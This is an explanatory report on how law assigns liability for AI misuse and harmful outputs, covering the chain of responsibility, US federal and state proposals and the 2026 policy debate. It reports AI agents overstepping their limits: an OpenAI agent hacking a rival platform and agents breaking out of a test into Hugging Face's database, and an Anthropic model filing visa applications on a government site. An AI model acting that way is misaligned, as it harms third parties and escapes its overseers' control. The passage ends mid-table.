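# Regulating AI Misuse and Harmful Outputs: Liability, Bans and Oversight of Powerful Models

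## Who is involved when an AI model causes harm, and what the law can do

A general-purpose AI model is a computer program trained on very large amounts of text, images or other data to perform many different tasks. It can answer questions, write code, make pictures and, with suitable software, operate a computer. These abilities can also cause harm. A scammer may use a model to write convincing emails, or a model may give dangerous advice to someone who trusts it. Legislators and courts therefore have to decide which acts and products to forbid, who must take precautions, and who pays when those precautions fail.

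Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm or break the law. A harmful output is text, an image, code or advice that harms someone or helps someone cause harm, whether or not the user meant harm. Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm above a very high threshold, which each law sets for itself. Rules against it fall mainly on the companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a report from an international organisation based in Beijing, finds that crime, false information and damage to critical systems have already become real harms to a considerable extent, but that the conditions that could trigger a catastrophe remain poorly understood.

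### From developer to victim

An AI model usually passes through several hands before it hurts anyone. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a legal study that Microsoft helped to fund, describe the chain. The developer trains the model. The deployer puts it to use or offers it to others, often after adapting it to a purpose such as customer service, and there may be several deployers in a row. The user gives the instructions. At the far end is the recipient, who experiences what the AI does without having had any part in producing it. The victim is often such a recipient, but can also be the user. (The EU's AI Act has different names for these roles: its "provider" is the developer, and its "deployer" is what Reed and colleagues call the user.)

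Each party knows and controls different things. The developer decides how to train and test the model and knows its limits and how it tends to fail, but does not know what people will do with it. The deployer chooses the setting in which harm may occur, but is often a smaller firm with less technical skill. The user knows the purpose best but may not know about faults the developer or deployer has already found, and the recipient has no control over any of this.

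People use AI models through systems built around them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 independent experts wrote for governments, gives the example of GPT-5, a model, and ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, web access and other software. A system may also include a filter that blocks harmful requests or answers. A developer can therefore build safeguards into the model, while a deployer can add them to the surrounding system or leave them out.

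A developer's control over a model also depends on how the model is released. When customers use it through the developer's servers, the developer can watch for abuse and close accounts. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that nobody can recall such a model after release, that its safeguards are easier to remove, and that people can run it where no one is monitoring.

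Even willing companies may fail to tell the next one what it needs to know. According to Reed and colleagues, a firm may keep a risk to itself for commercial reasons or not know that it has created one, or the risk may arise only when two firms' components are combined. *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (2026) similarly argues that auditors who examine each component alone can miss harm caused by how the components interact.

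The network is much larger than a chain of four. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) identified about 9,700 organisations in more than 13,000 public documents, or some 4,500 when those that appear only rarely are excluded. Many have several roles. OpenAI, for example, is a research laboratory, a model provider and the deployer of a chatbot, so someone harmed by ChatGPT has one company to pursue, while someone harmed by a small firm's product may have three or four.

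Reed and colleagues conclude that responsibility should follow each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The World Internet Conference likewise says it should reflect actual control. This principle leaves open how to assign responsibility when several parties could each have prevented the same injury.

### Three routes to harm and four cases

Harm can occur when a person misuses the model, when the model injures a user who meant no harm, or when an AI agent does something harmful that nobody asked for. An AI agent is a system that takes actions, such as running code or using websites, with little human direction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead divides the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks such as effects on employment, and it counts both misleading advice and agent failures as malfunctions. It helps to separate these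 two for legal purposes because a user who takes bad advice took part in the conversation, while an agent may damage the computer of someone who has never heard of the product.

Agents pose a separate problem because, as Reed and colleagues explain, the user sets the goal but the agent picks the means and can change them as it goes. A lawful and sensible instruction may therefore lead to an act that is neither.

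Four cases show how differently these routes can run.

In Case A, a user makes a sexual image of a real person. The user intends the act, and the victim is a third party who may learn of the image only after others have seen it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such abuse well documented, though nobody has systematic data on how common it is.

In Case B, a chatbot encourages a user's self-harm, so the user is the victim. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026), a primer for lawmakers and lawyers, describes two such lawsuits. A mother sued the companion service Character.AI over her son's suicide, alleging that the product's design was defective, and the parents of a sixteen-year-old sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had acted as a "suicide coach". Companies build companion chatbots to hold people's attention, so the feature that does harm may be working as intended,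 and "malfunction" may be the wrong word for it. Causation is also hard to prove, because many things affect a person's mental health and the company often holds the only records of how the person used the product.

In Case C, a criminal gets expert help from an AI model with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Criminal groups and attackers linked to states were already using general-purpose AI by the end of 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The evidence on weapons is less direct. Several developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. This is the case where misuse and catastrophic risk overlap, because one user's crime could kill many people.

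In Case D, an agent breaks into a computer system that nobody told it to attack. Reed and colleagues cite a July 2026 report in *The Times* that an OpenAI agent had hacked a rival platform by itself, as an example of conduct that would be criminal if a human did it.

### The legal tools

Every tool that lawmakers have for these cases is older than AI. *Criminal law* lets the state prosecute and punish a person for a forbidden act. A burglar, for example, can go to prison whether or not the householder sues. Serious crimes usually also require a guilty state of mind. Prosecutors can look for one in the user in cases A and C, but in case D they may find no human who had it.

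*Liability* is a legal duty to pay for harm, which courts enforce after the harm has happened. Its forms differ in what the injured person has to prove. In a *negligence* claim, they must prove that someone failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. For example, a shopkeeper who leaves a spill on the floor has to pay a customer who slips on it. *Product liability* makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective design, a manufacturing defect or a missing warning, such as when a ladder snaps under ordinary weight and someone falls. Under *strict liability*, taking care is no defence, so a demolition firm has to pay for a neighbour's cracked wall however carefully it laid the charges.

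These forms overlap. American courts generally hold makers strictly liable for manufacturing defects, but in design cases they often ask whether a reasonable alternative was available, which is much like a negligence test. This matters for case B, where the families object to the company's design, which every copy of the chatbot shares. Section 230, a 1996 US statute, adds a further complication because it shields online services from liability for content that others supply.

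The remaining tools can apply before anyone is injured. A *ban* forbids a product or an act outright, as many countries forbid builders to use asbestos. A statutory *duty of care* obliges a firm to take reasonable steps to protect people, and a regulator can enforce it before an accident happens, for example by fining a factory for an unguarded saw. Negligence also rests on a duty of care, but judges define that duty one lawsuit at a time. Curl and Rozenshtein point out that legislatures could write it down instead. *Licensing* goes furthest because nobody may begin without an authority's permission. A drug company, for instance, cannot sell a new medicine until a regulator has reviewed the trials.

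### Acting before harm or after it

Lawyers call rules that try to prevent harm *ex ante* and rules that respond to it *ex post*. Licensing and compulsory testing before release are *ex ante* rules, while orders to take down an image or report an accident are *ex post*. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that liability has elements of both. A company pays damages after the injury, but expecting to pay gives it a reason to prevent the injury.

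The case for acting early is strongest when harm is fast or irreversible. Damages cannot undo an epidemic, and they do little for a person whose fake nude picture has already spread around a school. But a preventive rule requires someone to predict the harm, and because AI has so many uses, the rule may also restrict a good deal of harmless activity. Waiting lets lawmakers learn from what goes wrong, but people are harmed in the meantime.

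The two approaches also place the costs on different people. Developers initially pay for preventive rules and typically pass the cost on to customers. When the law applies only after harm occurs, victims bear the loss and must seek compensation through a slow and uncertain process. That process works worst for people who cannot afford a lawyer and for large groups in which each person has lost only a little.

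Deterrence also has limits. Curl and Rozenshtein cite research on crime which found that the certainty of punishment deters far more than its severity. A heavy penalty is therefore a weak deterrent to an anonymous user abroad, who is unlikely to be caught. Curl and Rozenshtein expect any workable system to combine rules that apply before harm occurs with rules that apply afterward, but this leaves open which to use for each kind of harm.

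### Why "AI legislation" covers unlike things

Lawmakers in the American states introduced 1,208 bills on AI in 2025 and enacted 144, up from 634 and 99 the year before, according to *2025 State of State AI Policy* by the tracking service MultiState. *The State of State AI* (2025), from the privacy and technology think tank FPF, counted only bills likely to affect how private companies develop or deploy AI. It found 210, of which about 20 had passed. Both counts can be right because there is no agreed definition of an AI bill.

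Fewer states may now be passing such laws. Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026) found that 29 states had done so by mid-year, compared with 39 at the same point in 2025, and suggested that federal efforts at preemption, the displacement of state law by national law, might be a cause. The range of subjects has not narrowed. Tobey, Carr and Atleson's *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026) reports that the bills California's legislature passed in 2026 apply to employers, advertisers, large online platforms, healthcare providers, AI developers, chatbot companies and attorneys, among others. One bill would bar employers from relying solely on an automated system to dismiss a worker.

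Curl and Rozenshtein illustrate the confusion with two laws that the press has described as landmark AI legislation. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 was written to address bias in automated decisions such as hiring. California's SB 53, of 2025, is aimed at catastrophic risk and requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Copying either law would not address case A or case B.

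They propose sorting laws by the type of harm, the design of the rule, and the party it applies to. They list six types of harm: false or deceptive content (where they put sexual deepfakes), bias, loss of privacy, economic harm, threats to security, and psychological harm. Case D fits least well, since their discussion of security is mostly about human attackers. They place the parties along a longer chain of seven stages, from chip makers to the user.

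| Stage | Who is there | Example of a rule or proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chip designers and manufacturers | Export controls on advanced chips |
| 2 | Cloud computing providers | Identity checks on foreign customers (proposed) |
| 3 | Data suppliers | Consent before collecting biometric data, in Illinois |
| 4 | Model developers | Safety frameworks and incident reports under California's SB 53 |
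| 5 | Application deployers | Illinois's ban on AI therapy chatbots |
| 6 | Platforms that carry content, goods or labour | Identity checks on buyers of hazardous chemicals (proposed) |
| 7 | End users | Criminal penalties for publishing sexual deepfakes |

One company can operate at several stages. Google, for example, rents out computing power, supplies data through YouTube, trains models and offers its own chatbot. Rules at the early stages affect everyone who depends on those stages, including people with harmless uses, so a limit on chips restrains medical research as much as weapons work. Rules at the later stages can target a specific harmful use, but only if someone can observe it and find the person responsible.

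To choose among the stages, Curl and Rozenshtein start from an old principle of liability law, that the loss should fall on whoever could have prevented it at the lowest cost. They give the example of a model that produces plausible but false medical advice, which someone relies on. The developer could have trained the model to be more cautious, the deployer could have added a warning, the platform that spread the advice could have labelled it, and the user could have checked it. The principle settles little by itself, because reasonable people will disagree about which of these would have cost least. Curl and Rozenshtein lean towards placing liability on developers and deployers for unpredictable failures of the system, and on the user for intentional misuse, since the user decides whether to use the tool for harm.

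## The view that the misuser should answer and existing law is enough

Curl and Rozenshtein are inclined to think that the user who chose to do harm should answer for deliberate misuse. If so, lawmakers may seem to have little left to do, because fraud and hacking are crimes whatever tools the criminal uses. Some politicians, investors and technologists conclude that AI needs few new rules. They hold both that the misuser should answer, not the company that made the model, and that courts and prosecutors already have the powers they need. Someone can accept the second claim and reject the first, and in September 2026 senior figures around President Trump came close to doing so.

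### The case for leaving the law as it is

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist and AI entrepreneur quoted in From the New World's *Stop Losing on AI Liability*, compares a general-purpose model to an electric motor because both have many uses. A motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. Ng argues that if manufacturers had to pay whenever anyone used a motor harmfully, they would close down or make motors too small for most purposes, and the public would lose the beneficial uses as well as the harmful ones. He was arguing against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill on frontier models that the governor vetoed, and would rather have lawmakers focus on particular applications.

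The analogy also suggests that the user is to blame, since in cases A and C the user forms the plan, writes the instructions and commits the crime. The developer usually knows nothing of it, and millions of its other customers make similar requests with no bad purpose. A security engineer testing a bank's defences may ask a model the same questions as a burglar. If the developer must pay for the harm the burglar causes, it has a reason to refuse both of them.

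Wrongdoers do not escape the law by using AI. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which invests in AI companies and so has a stake in who is held liable, reviews the existing law in *a guide to crafting a liability regime*. Someone who uses AI to commit fraud is still guilty of fraud. Civil rights law, consumer protection law and negligence law also apply to conduct that involves AI, and they have adapted to new technologies before.

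Some people with no such stake agree that existing law can cover AI harms. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing on 30 September 2026 that state tort law (the law of civil wrongs, which includes negligence) and the Federal Trade Commission's power over unfair and deceptive practices could both be used, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Ryan Clarkson, whose law firm has sued several AI providers, takes a similar view of consumer protection and product liability law in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). But both men want to use existing law against AI companies, and Ohm also urged Congress to make developers strictly liable, so their agreement about the law doesn't support the claim that the misuser alone should answer.

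The remaining argument is that open-ended liability, where a company cannot predict how many claims it may face or how large they will be, deters innovation. According to a reply by LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law fears that differing state rules would stifle innovation and burden smaller developers most. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* argues more broadly that American tort law already keeps many products and services from existing, and that juries routinely find fault with products that expert regulators have approved as safe. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, adds that strict liability could curtail open-source AI. Such a rule would be hard on publishers of open-weight models, since they give up control at release.

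It is hard to say how much useful work liability would prevent, because nobody can count the products that companies never made. According to a post on The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors, people have long raised the same worry about liability for defective designs in many industries, and courts have generally allowed the claims anyway, partly because the threat of paying damages pushes inventors towards safer designs. Frazier thinks it premature to rely on existing tort law for AI, because norms are still forming and judges lack the technical expertise. That may be a good reason to keep developers out of court, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that existing law is enough.

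Ng's motor comparison is also weaker than it looks, because a developer that runs its model on its own servers still controls who uses it, while a motor manufacturer has no further contact with the motor after the sale. The comparison fits open-weight models much better.

A more practical objection is that punishing the misuser may leave the victim uncompensated. LawAI points out that courts may treat a criminal's deliberate act as an *intervening cause*, an event that breaks the legal chain between a company's earlier carelessness and the injury. The developer then owes nothing, and the victim can sue only the criminal, who may be hostile, hard to find and short of money.

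### What the White House proposed in March 2026

On 20 March the White House (2026) put much of this view into its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, which follows an executive order of December 2025. The framework is a set of proposals for Congress to enact, as CSET's *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation* explains, so it has no legal force.

In the part on children, the White House asks Congress to avoid "open-ended liability" and vague standards about permissible content, which it says could lead to excessive litigation. Elsewhere it asks Congress to create no new federal rulemaking body for AI and to work through existing regulators and industry-led standards. It addresses misuse at the very end, in a list of limits on states. It says states should not regulate AI development or unduly burden Americans who use AI for things that would be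 lawful without it, and should not be allowed "to penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models".

The same part recommends that states keep the power to enforce "laws of general applicability" (laws that apply to everyone, with or without AI) against both developers and users. These include laws that protect children and consumers and prevent fraud. It also recommends that Congress not override states' general laws against child sexual abuse material, even where AI generated it.

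The clause on third parties does less than its critics feared in some of the four cases and more in others. In case C a criminal breaks the law with the model's help, which is what the clause describes, so a state could punish the criminal but not the developer. The same is true in case A if making or sharing the image is unlawful, except that a general law on abuse material might still apply to the developer. In case B the chatbot company may be the only one that broke the law, if anyone did, so the clause gives it no obvious protection. The White House wants Congress to require features that reduce the risk of self-harm on services that minors are likely to use. In case D the agent itself commits the harmful act, so again there may be no third party to blame.

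Engadget's *The White House proposes new AI policy framework that supersedes state laws* called the idea particularly problematic because of sexually explicit images of children and users' suicides. Going by the wording, the objection is stronger for the images than for the suicides.

The word "penalize" is also unclear. If it covers only fines and prosecutions, victims could still sue, but if it also covers damages, the clause comes close to immunity. *White House AI framework stakes out national policy position*, by the law firm Proskauer, describes the clause as something like a liability shield but distinguishes it from Section 230, which covers only content that others supply. The proposal would limit what states can do about other people's unlawful conduct, so it would apply even where nobody has published anything, such as when a model helps someone write malicious code.

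Tran (2026), in *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*, asks where a developer's duty to design a product well ends and a third party's conduct begins. Some laws clearly regulate the company's own conduct. California's SB 243 requires the operators of companion chatbots to have protocols for users in crisis, and an operator without them is at fault regardless of what any user did. But if a state required a company to monitor how people use its model and adapt its safeguards as their habits change, the company could argue that the state was penalising it for what its users do. Tran expects this problem to affect legislatures before courts, since legislatures might write only narrow duties that are sure to survive in court. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, thought the framework might be too contradictory to be useful, according to Engadget.

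### The turn towards developer liability in autumn 2026

Six months later the administration was talking mostly about developers' responsibility. In July, OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and into the database of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. In September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. On 15 September a House committee asked Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about safety. Bracken (2026) reports in *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs* that Bessent said the best guarantee of safety is for the creators of AI to be liable for what they build. Bessent urged both houses of Congress to refuse the laboratories an exemption. A few days later, according to Pringle (2026) in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, Bessent said that OpenAI's management was responsible for the Hugging Face break-in and that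 the laboratories could slow down whenever they liked.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead official on AI and still an adviser to the president, had taken the same position on 13 September. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks wants product liability to discipline AI companies, instead of having the government approve models before release. In an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks also suggested that fears of AI harming people were overblown.

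The companies' requests are less clear than Bessent made them sound. Amodei's plan included a waiver, which Bracken describes as narrow, for certain safety conversations between companies. Senator Josh Hawley called the request an antitrust exemption in a post reproduced in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026). Permission for competitors to discuss a slowdown is different from immunity from liability when a model hurts someone. However, OpenAI had supported an Illinois bill that would have given developers something much closer to immunity.

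On 9 October the administration went beyond opposing exemptions and told companies to disclose incidents involving their models immediately and to remedy any harm. The instructions came from the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force on AI. Its statement, quoted by Eastland (2026) in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, warned that it would not tolerate late notice, inadequate correction or "a failure to take responsibility". The news outlet Axios first published the statement in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). A disclosure by Anthropic had prompted it. During testing, one of the company's models submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the State Department's website, according to Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*.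 The department processed none of them.

The task force called disclosure a national security obligation, but Aydogan notes that it named no penalty or means of enforcement. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, although Emil Michael, a defence official and one of its leaders, is to build a system for laboratories to report breaches and other problems.

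The visa applications are a weak argument for relying on liability, because they injured nobody enough to start a lawsuit and the State Department learned of them from Anthropic. The threat of damages gives a company a reason to be careful, but also a reason to keep quiet about incidents that outsiders have not noticed. The task force was asking for information, which litigation produces late and only if someone sues. Requiring companies to report incidents promptly, and penalizing those that do not, would take a new rule of the kind that Bessent and Sacks thought unnecessary.

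### Can both positions be held?

In March the White House wanted to protect developers from the consequences of other people's crimes, and in September its officials wanted developers to be liable for what they build. These positions are compatible for some harms, because a government can hold companies responsible for how their products behave and criminals responsible for their crimes. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI was running the test, so there was no outside misuser to blame. There is also no outside misuser when a chatbot encourages a teenager's self-harm.

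They conflict when a criminal succeeds because the developer was careless. Suppose a developer releases a model with a filter it knows is easy to defeat, and a criminal defeats it and uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital sues the developer for negligence. The framework lets a state enforce laws of general applicability, including negligence law, against developers. But the suit would also make the developer pay for a third party's unlawful conduct involving its model, which the framework forbids states to allow if "penalize" includes damages. The framework has no rule for which clause prevails. Bessent's principle would let the hospital recover, and Ng's probably would not. Most American tort law is state law, so whether the liability that Bessent and Sacks rely on would exist at all in case C depends on which clause prevails.

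A narrower shield would remove most of the conflict. Congress could protect developers from liability that rests only on a user's crime, but still allow claims that their own safeguards were unreasonable. Nobody would owe damages merely for making a useful tool, which is the persuasive part of the motor analogy. Courts would again have to decide the hard question of which safeguards are reasonable.

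Even without a liability shield, developers dispute the liability that officials say already exists. Families have sued chatbot developers over suicides and violence against others under ordinary negligence and product liability law, according to an analysis in Just Security. The developers answer that a chatbot is a service, not a product, and that they owe no duty of care to people who use one for therapy. They may lose, but if they win, the general law that was supposed to make new rules unnecessary will not cover these cases. Eastland reports that legal experts have similar doubts about agents, partly because hacking law generally requires proof of intent. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, that an agent could do something that would be a crime for a human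 and leave no one liable.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the AI industry, makes a more basic objection. He agrees with Sacks that companies should pay for the damage they cause, but denies that this is a reason not to regulate them. That seems logically right. Carmakers, for example, face both safety standards and lawsuits. Sacks's argument also requires that liability alone would deter enough harm, and the law as of autumn 2026 gives little reason to be confident that it would.

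### Two bills that would limit what developers pay

Two proposals respond to the worry about open-ended liability. Both would protect developers from certain lawsuits if they publish specified information. Lawyers call this conditional protection a *safe harbour*.

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act, or RISE Act, in June 2025. The bill concerns professionals, such as doctors and lawyers, who use AI to serve clients. If an AI error harmed a client, the client could not sue the developer, provided the developer had published a model card and a model specification and kept them up to date. The model card describes how the developer trained and tested the model and where it tends to fail, and the specification sets out how the developer intends the model to behave. The protection would not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct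 or fraud.

The reasoning is that a professional already has a duty to check the work, often carries insurance, and can judge a tool properly once its limits are public. The bill would not protect a company that offers a chatbot directly to the public, so it would not change case B. Congress has not passed the bill, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027.

The main reply is that disclosing a weakness does not fix it. A doctor may learn from a model card that a model misreads one scan in a hundred, but not which one. The doctor or the patient would then bear the loss from a fault that only the developer could fix, and the developer would have less reason to fix it after publishing the card. The patient may never have known that the doctor was using AI.

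Illinois's SB 3444, the bill that OpenAI supported, would protect the developers of frontier models from liability for "critical harms", which it defines as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least a billion dollars of property damage. A developer would qualify if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published reports on safety, security and transparency. The case for the bill is that a single claim could exceed the worth of most companies, that no insurer could easily price the risk, and that the reports would give the public information it might not otherwise get. Bracken still referred to it as a bill in September 2026.

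Critics reply that the protection would apply only when the damage is most severe. Recklessness means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, so a developer that overlooked a danger any competent engineer would have noticed would be merely negligent and would owe nothing. The same developer could have to pay for ten deaths under ordinary law but be immune for a hundred. The reporting condition does little to prevent this, because a developer can accurately describe poor safeguards. LawAI recommends nearly the reverse. It would hold developers and some deployers strictly liable when an attack on critical infrastructure, or a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon, causes harm, because they have the most control over who gets access to a powerful system and the most money to compensate victims.

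## The view that developers should pay for the harm their models cause

LawAI's proposal for strict liability reflects a wider view that the company that trained a model should normally pay when the model harms someone. Senators of both parties, consumer groups and organisations worried about catastrophic risk hold versions of this view. Unlike Bessent and Sacks, most of them doubt that existing law already makes developers pay, and they want legislatures to put that liability in statute.

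### Why the developer

Much of the case rests on what developers know. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the risks of advanced AI, has drafted a bill for state legislatures to copy, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. According to the bill's findings, frontier developers have "functionally exclusive access" to the design choices, training data, test results and controls that determine whether a model is reasonably safe. A school that buys a chatbot for its pupils cannot retrain the model and may never see the tests it failed, so making the school pay would do little to get the fault fixed.

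Supporters also think developers should pay for the losses their models cause because they profit from those models. The price of a model would then reflect the harm it does. The institute also found that developers now often use contracts to pass liability on to customers who have little ability to test the model.

Liability is also attractive because it sets a goal and lets the company choose the method. A regulator who wants fewer dangerous conversations about self-harm has to prescribe a measure, such as a filter or an age check, and the rule may soon be out of date. A company that expects to pay for injuries can use whatever works. The Center for Humane Technology's *New AI LEAD Act Sets Out to Hold Companies Liable* makes this argument and adds that consumers hurt by AI products have no clear route to compensation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot and the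 Net* (2025) calls liability the stick. The carrot is immunity in exchange for audits or disclosure, as in the RISE Act.

The argument from knowledge is weaker where the harm depends on the setting, such as when a clinic puts a general-purpose chatbot in front of suicidal patients without telling the developer. Letting companies choose their own method also has a drawback, since a company may not find out whether it did enough until a jury decides.

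### The AI LEAD Act

Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced a US Senate bill based on this view, the *AI LEAD Act* (S. 2937). *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*, by the law firm Leake Andersson, dates the bill's introduction to 29 September 2025 and traces part of the bill to a model act by the American Legislative Exchange Council, a conservative group. Congress has not passed the bill, and like the RISE Act it will lapse in January 2027.

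The bill defines an AI system so broadly that it would cover a bank's credit-scoring program as well as a frontier model, and it sets no minimum company size. A developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system. A deployer is anyone who uses or operates one, for themselves or for others, which includes a person using one at home.

A claimant can win against a developer on any of four grounds, and has to show that the facts are more likely true than not:

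1. The developer failed to take reasonable care over the design.
2. The developer failed to take reasonable care to give adequate instructions or warnings.
3. The developer made a specific promise about the product, and the product did not live up to it.
4. The product was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when someone used or misused it in a reasonably foreseeable way.

Whatever the ground for the claim, the claimant must also prove that the failure or defect was a *proximate cause* of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to hold someone responsible. Harm includes death, injury, property damage, financial loss, damage to reputation and emotional distress.

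Under the first ground's *reasonable alternative design* test, the claimant must show that a different design would have reduced a foreseeable risk and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. If a car's fuel tank explodes in a collision, an engineer might testify that moving the tank would have cost a few dollars. For a chatbot, an expert might point to a rival model that refuses the request that led to the injury. The developer can reply that retraining a model to fix one fault may make it worse at something else, which the claimant will find hard to disprove without retraining the model.

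The claimant can skip the test if the design is "manifestly unreasonable". Leake Andersson points out that the bill does not define the phrase. In American law the standard example is an exploding cigar, which nobody can make safer without turning it into an ordinary cigar. A claimant's lawyer might similarly argue that nobody can make a romantic companion chatbot for ten-year-olds safer without turning it into a different product.

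The fourth ground is strict liability, which applies even if the victim never bought anything from the developer. The bill attaches the alternative-design test to the first ground, so a claimant could plead the fourth to try to avoid the test. The fourth ground uses the wording of a 1965 summary of American law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, while the alternative-design test follows the institute's 1998 revision. Developers would surely argue that any complaint about design has to meet the newer test. If they lost that argument, the bill would be much harsher than its first ground suggests.

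The definition of design covers "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer could not defend itself by saying that nobody meant the model to have a dangerous ability. Because the fourth ground covers foreseeable misuse, a developer could also owe damages for what a criminal does in case C. The White House framework would stop states from imposing this liability, at least if "penalize" includes damages.

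Timing may cause more difficulty, because the claimant has to show a defect that existed "at the time of sale or distribution". That test suits a physical product, such as a ladder, better than an online service. The UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* observes that a chatbot that was safe at launch may become harmful later. The bill does not state whether each update counts as a new distribution.

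A deployer takes on the developer's liability if it substantially modifies the system or causes the harm by intentionally misusing it. A modification is substantial only if it changes what the system is for or how it works, and the developer neither authorised it nor could reasonably have anticipated it. A small firm that uses a model as the developer intended is therefore unlikely to be held liable unless the developer is insolvent, outside the court's jurisdiction or otherwise unable to answer for the harm. In that case, the deployer is liable in the developer's place and can try to recover the money from it later, though a claim against a bankrupt company may be worth nothing. If the developer is in court and can pay, the judge must dismiss the claim against a deployer that did nothing wrong.

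Under the bill, the US Attorney General, a state attorney general, an individual or a class of individuals could sue in federal court. The list omits companies, although the bill elsewhere refers to harm to businesses and defines a "person" to include a corporation. Read literally, the bill would give a company no federal claim of its own if an AI agent hacked it. Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, the harm and its cause, not counting any time when the victim is under 18. Contract terms that waive these rights or unreasonably limit liability would be unenforceable. States could keep stronger protections.

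The Senate Judiciary Committee's bill summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, says the bill would apply to any lawsuit filed after enactment, even over earlier harm. Covering earlier harm would help families whose children have already died, but the argument from incentives doesn't support it, because a new law can't change how careful anyone was in the past.

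### Other American proposals

Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, released a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages on 18 March 2026, two days before the White House asked Congress to avoid open-ended liability. The law firm Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) describes liability provisions that closely resemble those in the AI LEAD Act. Developers would face claims for negligence, strict liability and broken warranties, with the same exception for manifestly unreasonable designs. Deployers would be liable as developers if they substantially modified or intentionally misused a system. The main difference is that Blackburn's draft would also repeal Section 230 two years after enactment, so platforms that carry harmful AI content would lose their legal protection too.

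The Future of Life Institute's model bill is narrower because it covers only frontier models, which it defines mainly by what they could do without meaningful human control, such as cause death or disrupt critical infrastructure. It is stricter in other ways. It treats these models as products even when companies supply them as a service, so developers could no longer argue in court that they are not products. The developer counts as the manufacturer unless it proves that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) does not count as a substantial alteration, nor does any change that the developer should have known the release would enable. A company that published an open-weight model would therefore struggle to avoid liability by arguing that it did not expect someone to remove the safeguards.

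Anyone in the chain who helped cause the harm could be *jointly and severally liable*, which normally means the victim can collect the full sum from any one of them, and they must divide the cost among themselves. The AI LEAD Act uses the same phrase but applies it only to "the portion of harm caused by that person's conduct", which removes most of the benefit to victims.

Courts would decide whether a model is defective by applying the state's existing product liability law and considering a long list of further factors. These include whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time, whether its safeguards resisted foreseeable attempts to defeat them, and whether independent testers examined it before release. Developers would have to keep records for at least six years, and a court could infer that any missing records were unfavorable to the developer. The list makes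 the law more predictable, but it weakens the claim that liability lets companies choose how to prevent harm, because a careful lawyer would treat each factor as a requirement. The Future of Life Institute's separate bill on catastrophes, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), would impose strict liability on frontier developers.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, went further on fault in a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act (CLAIM Act), released on 7 October 2026 in a statement carried by the Targeted News Service. The draft concerns harm by developers' agents, and Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue. According to Stanciuc, developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. Courts would therefore not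 have to decide whether a developer took reasonable care, the question that decides most negligence cases. The rule fits case D, where the victim did not use the product, better than case B, where the victim did.

| Proposal | Who would answer first | Would reasonable care protect the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act (Senate bill, 2025) | Developers of any AI system | Yes on design and warnings; no on a broken promise or a dangerous defect |
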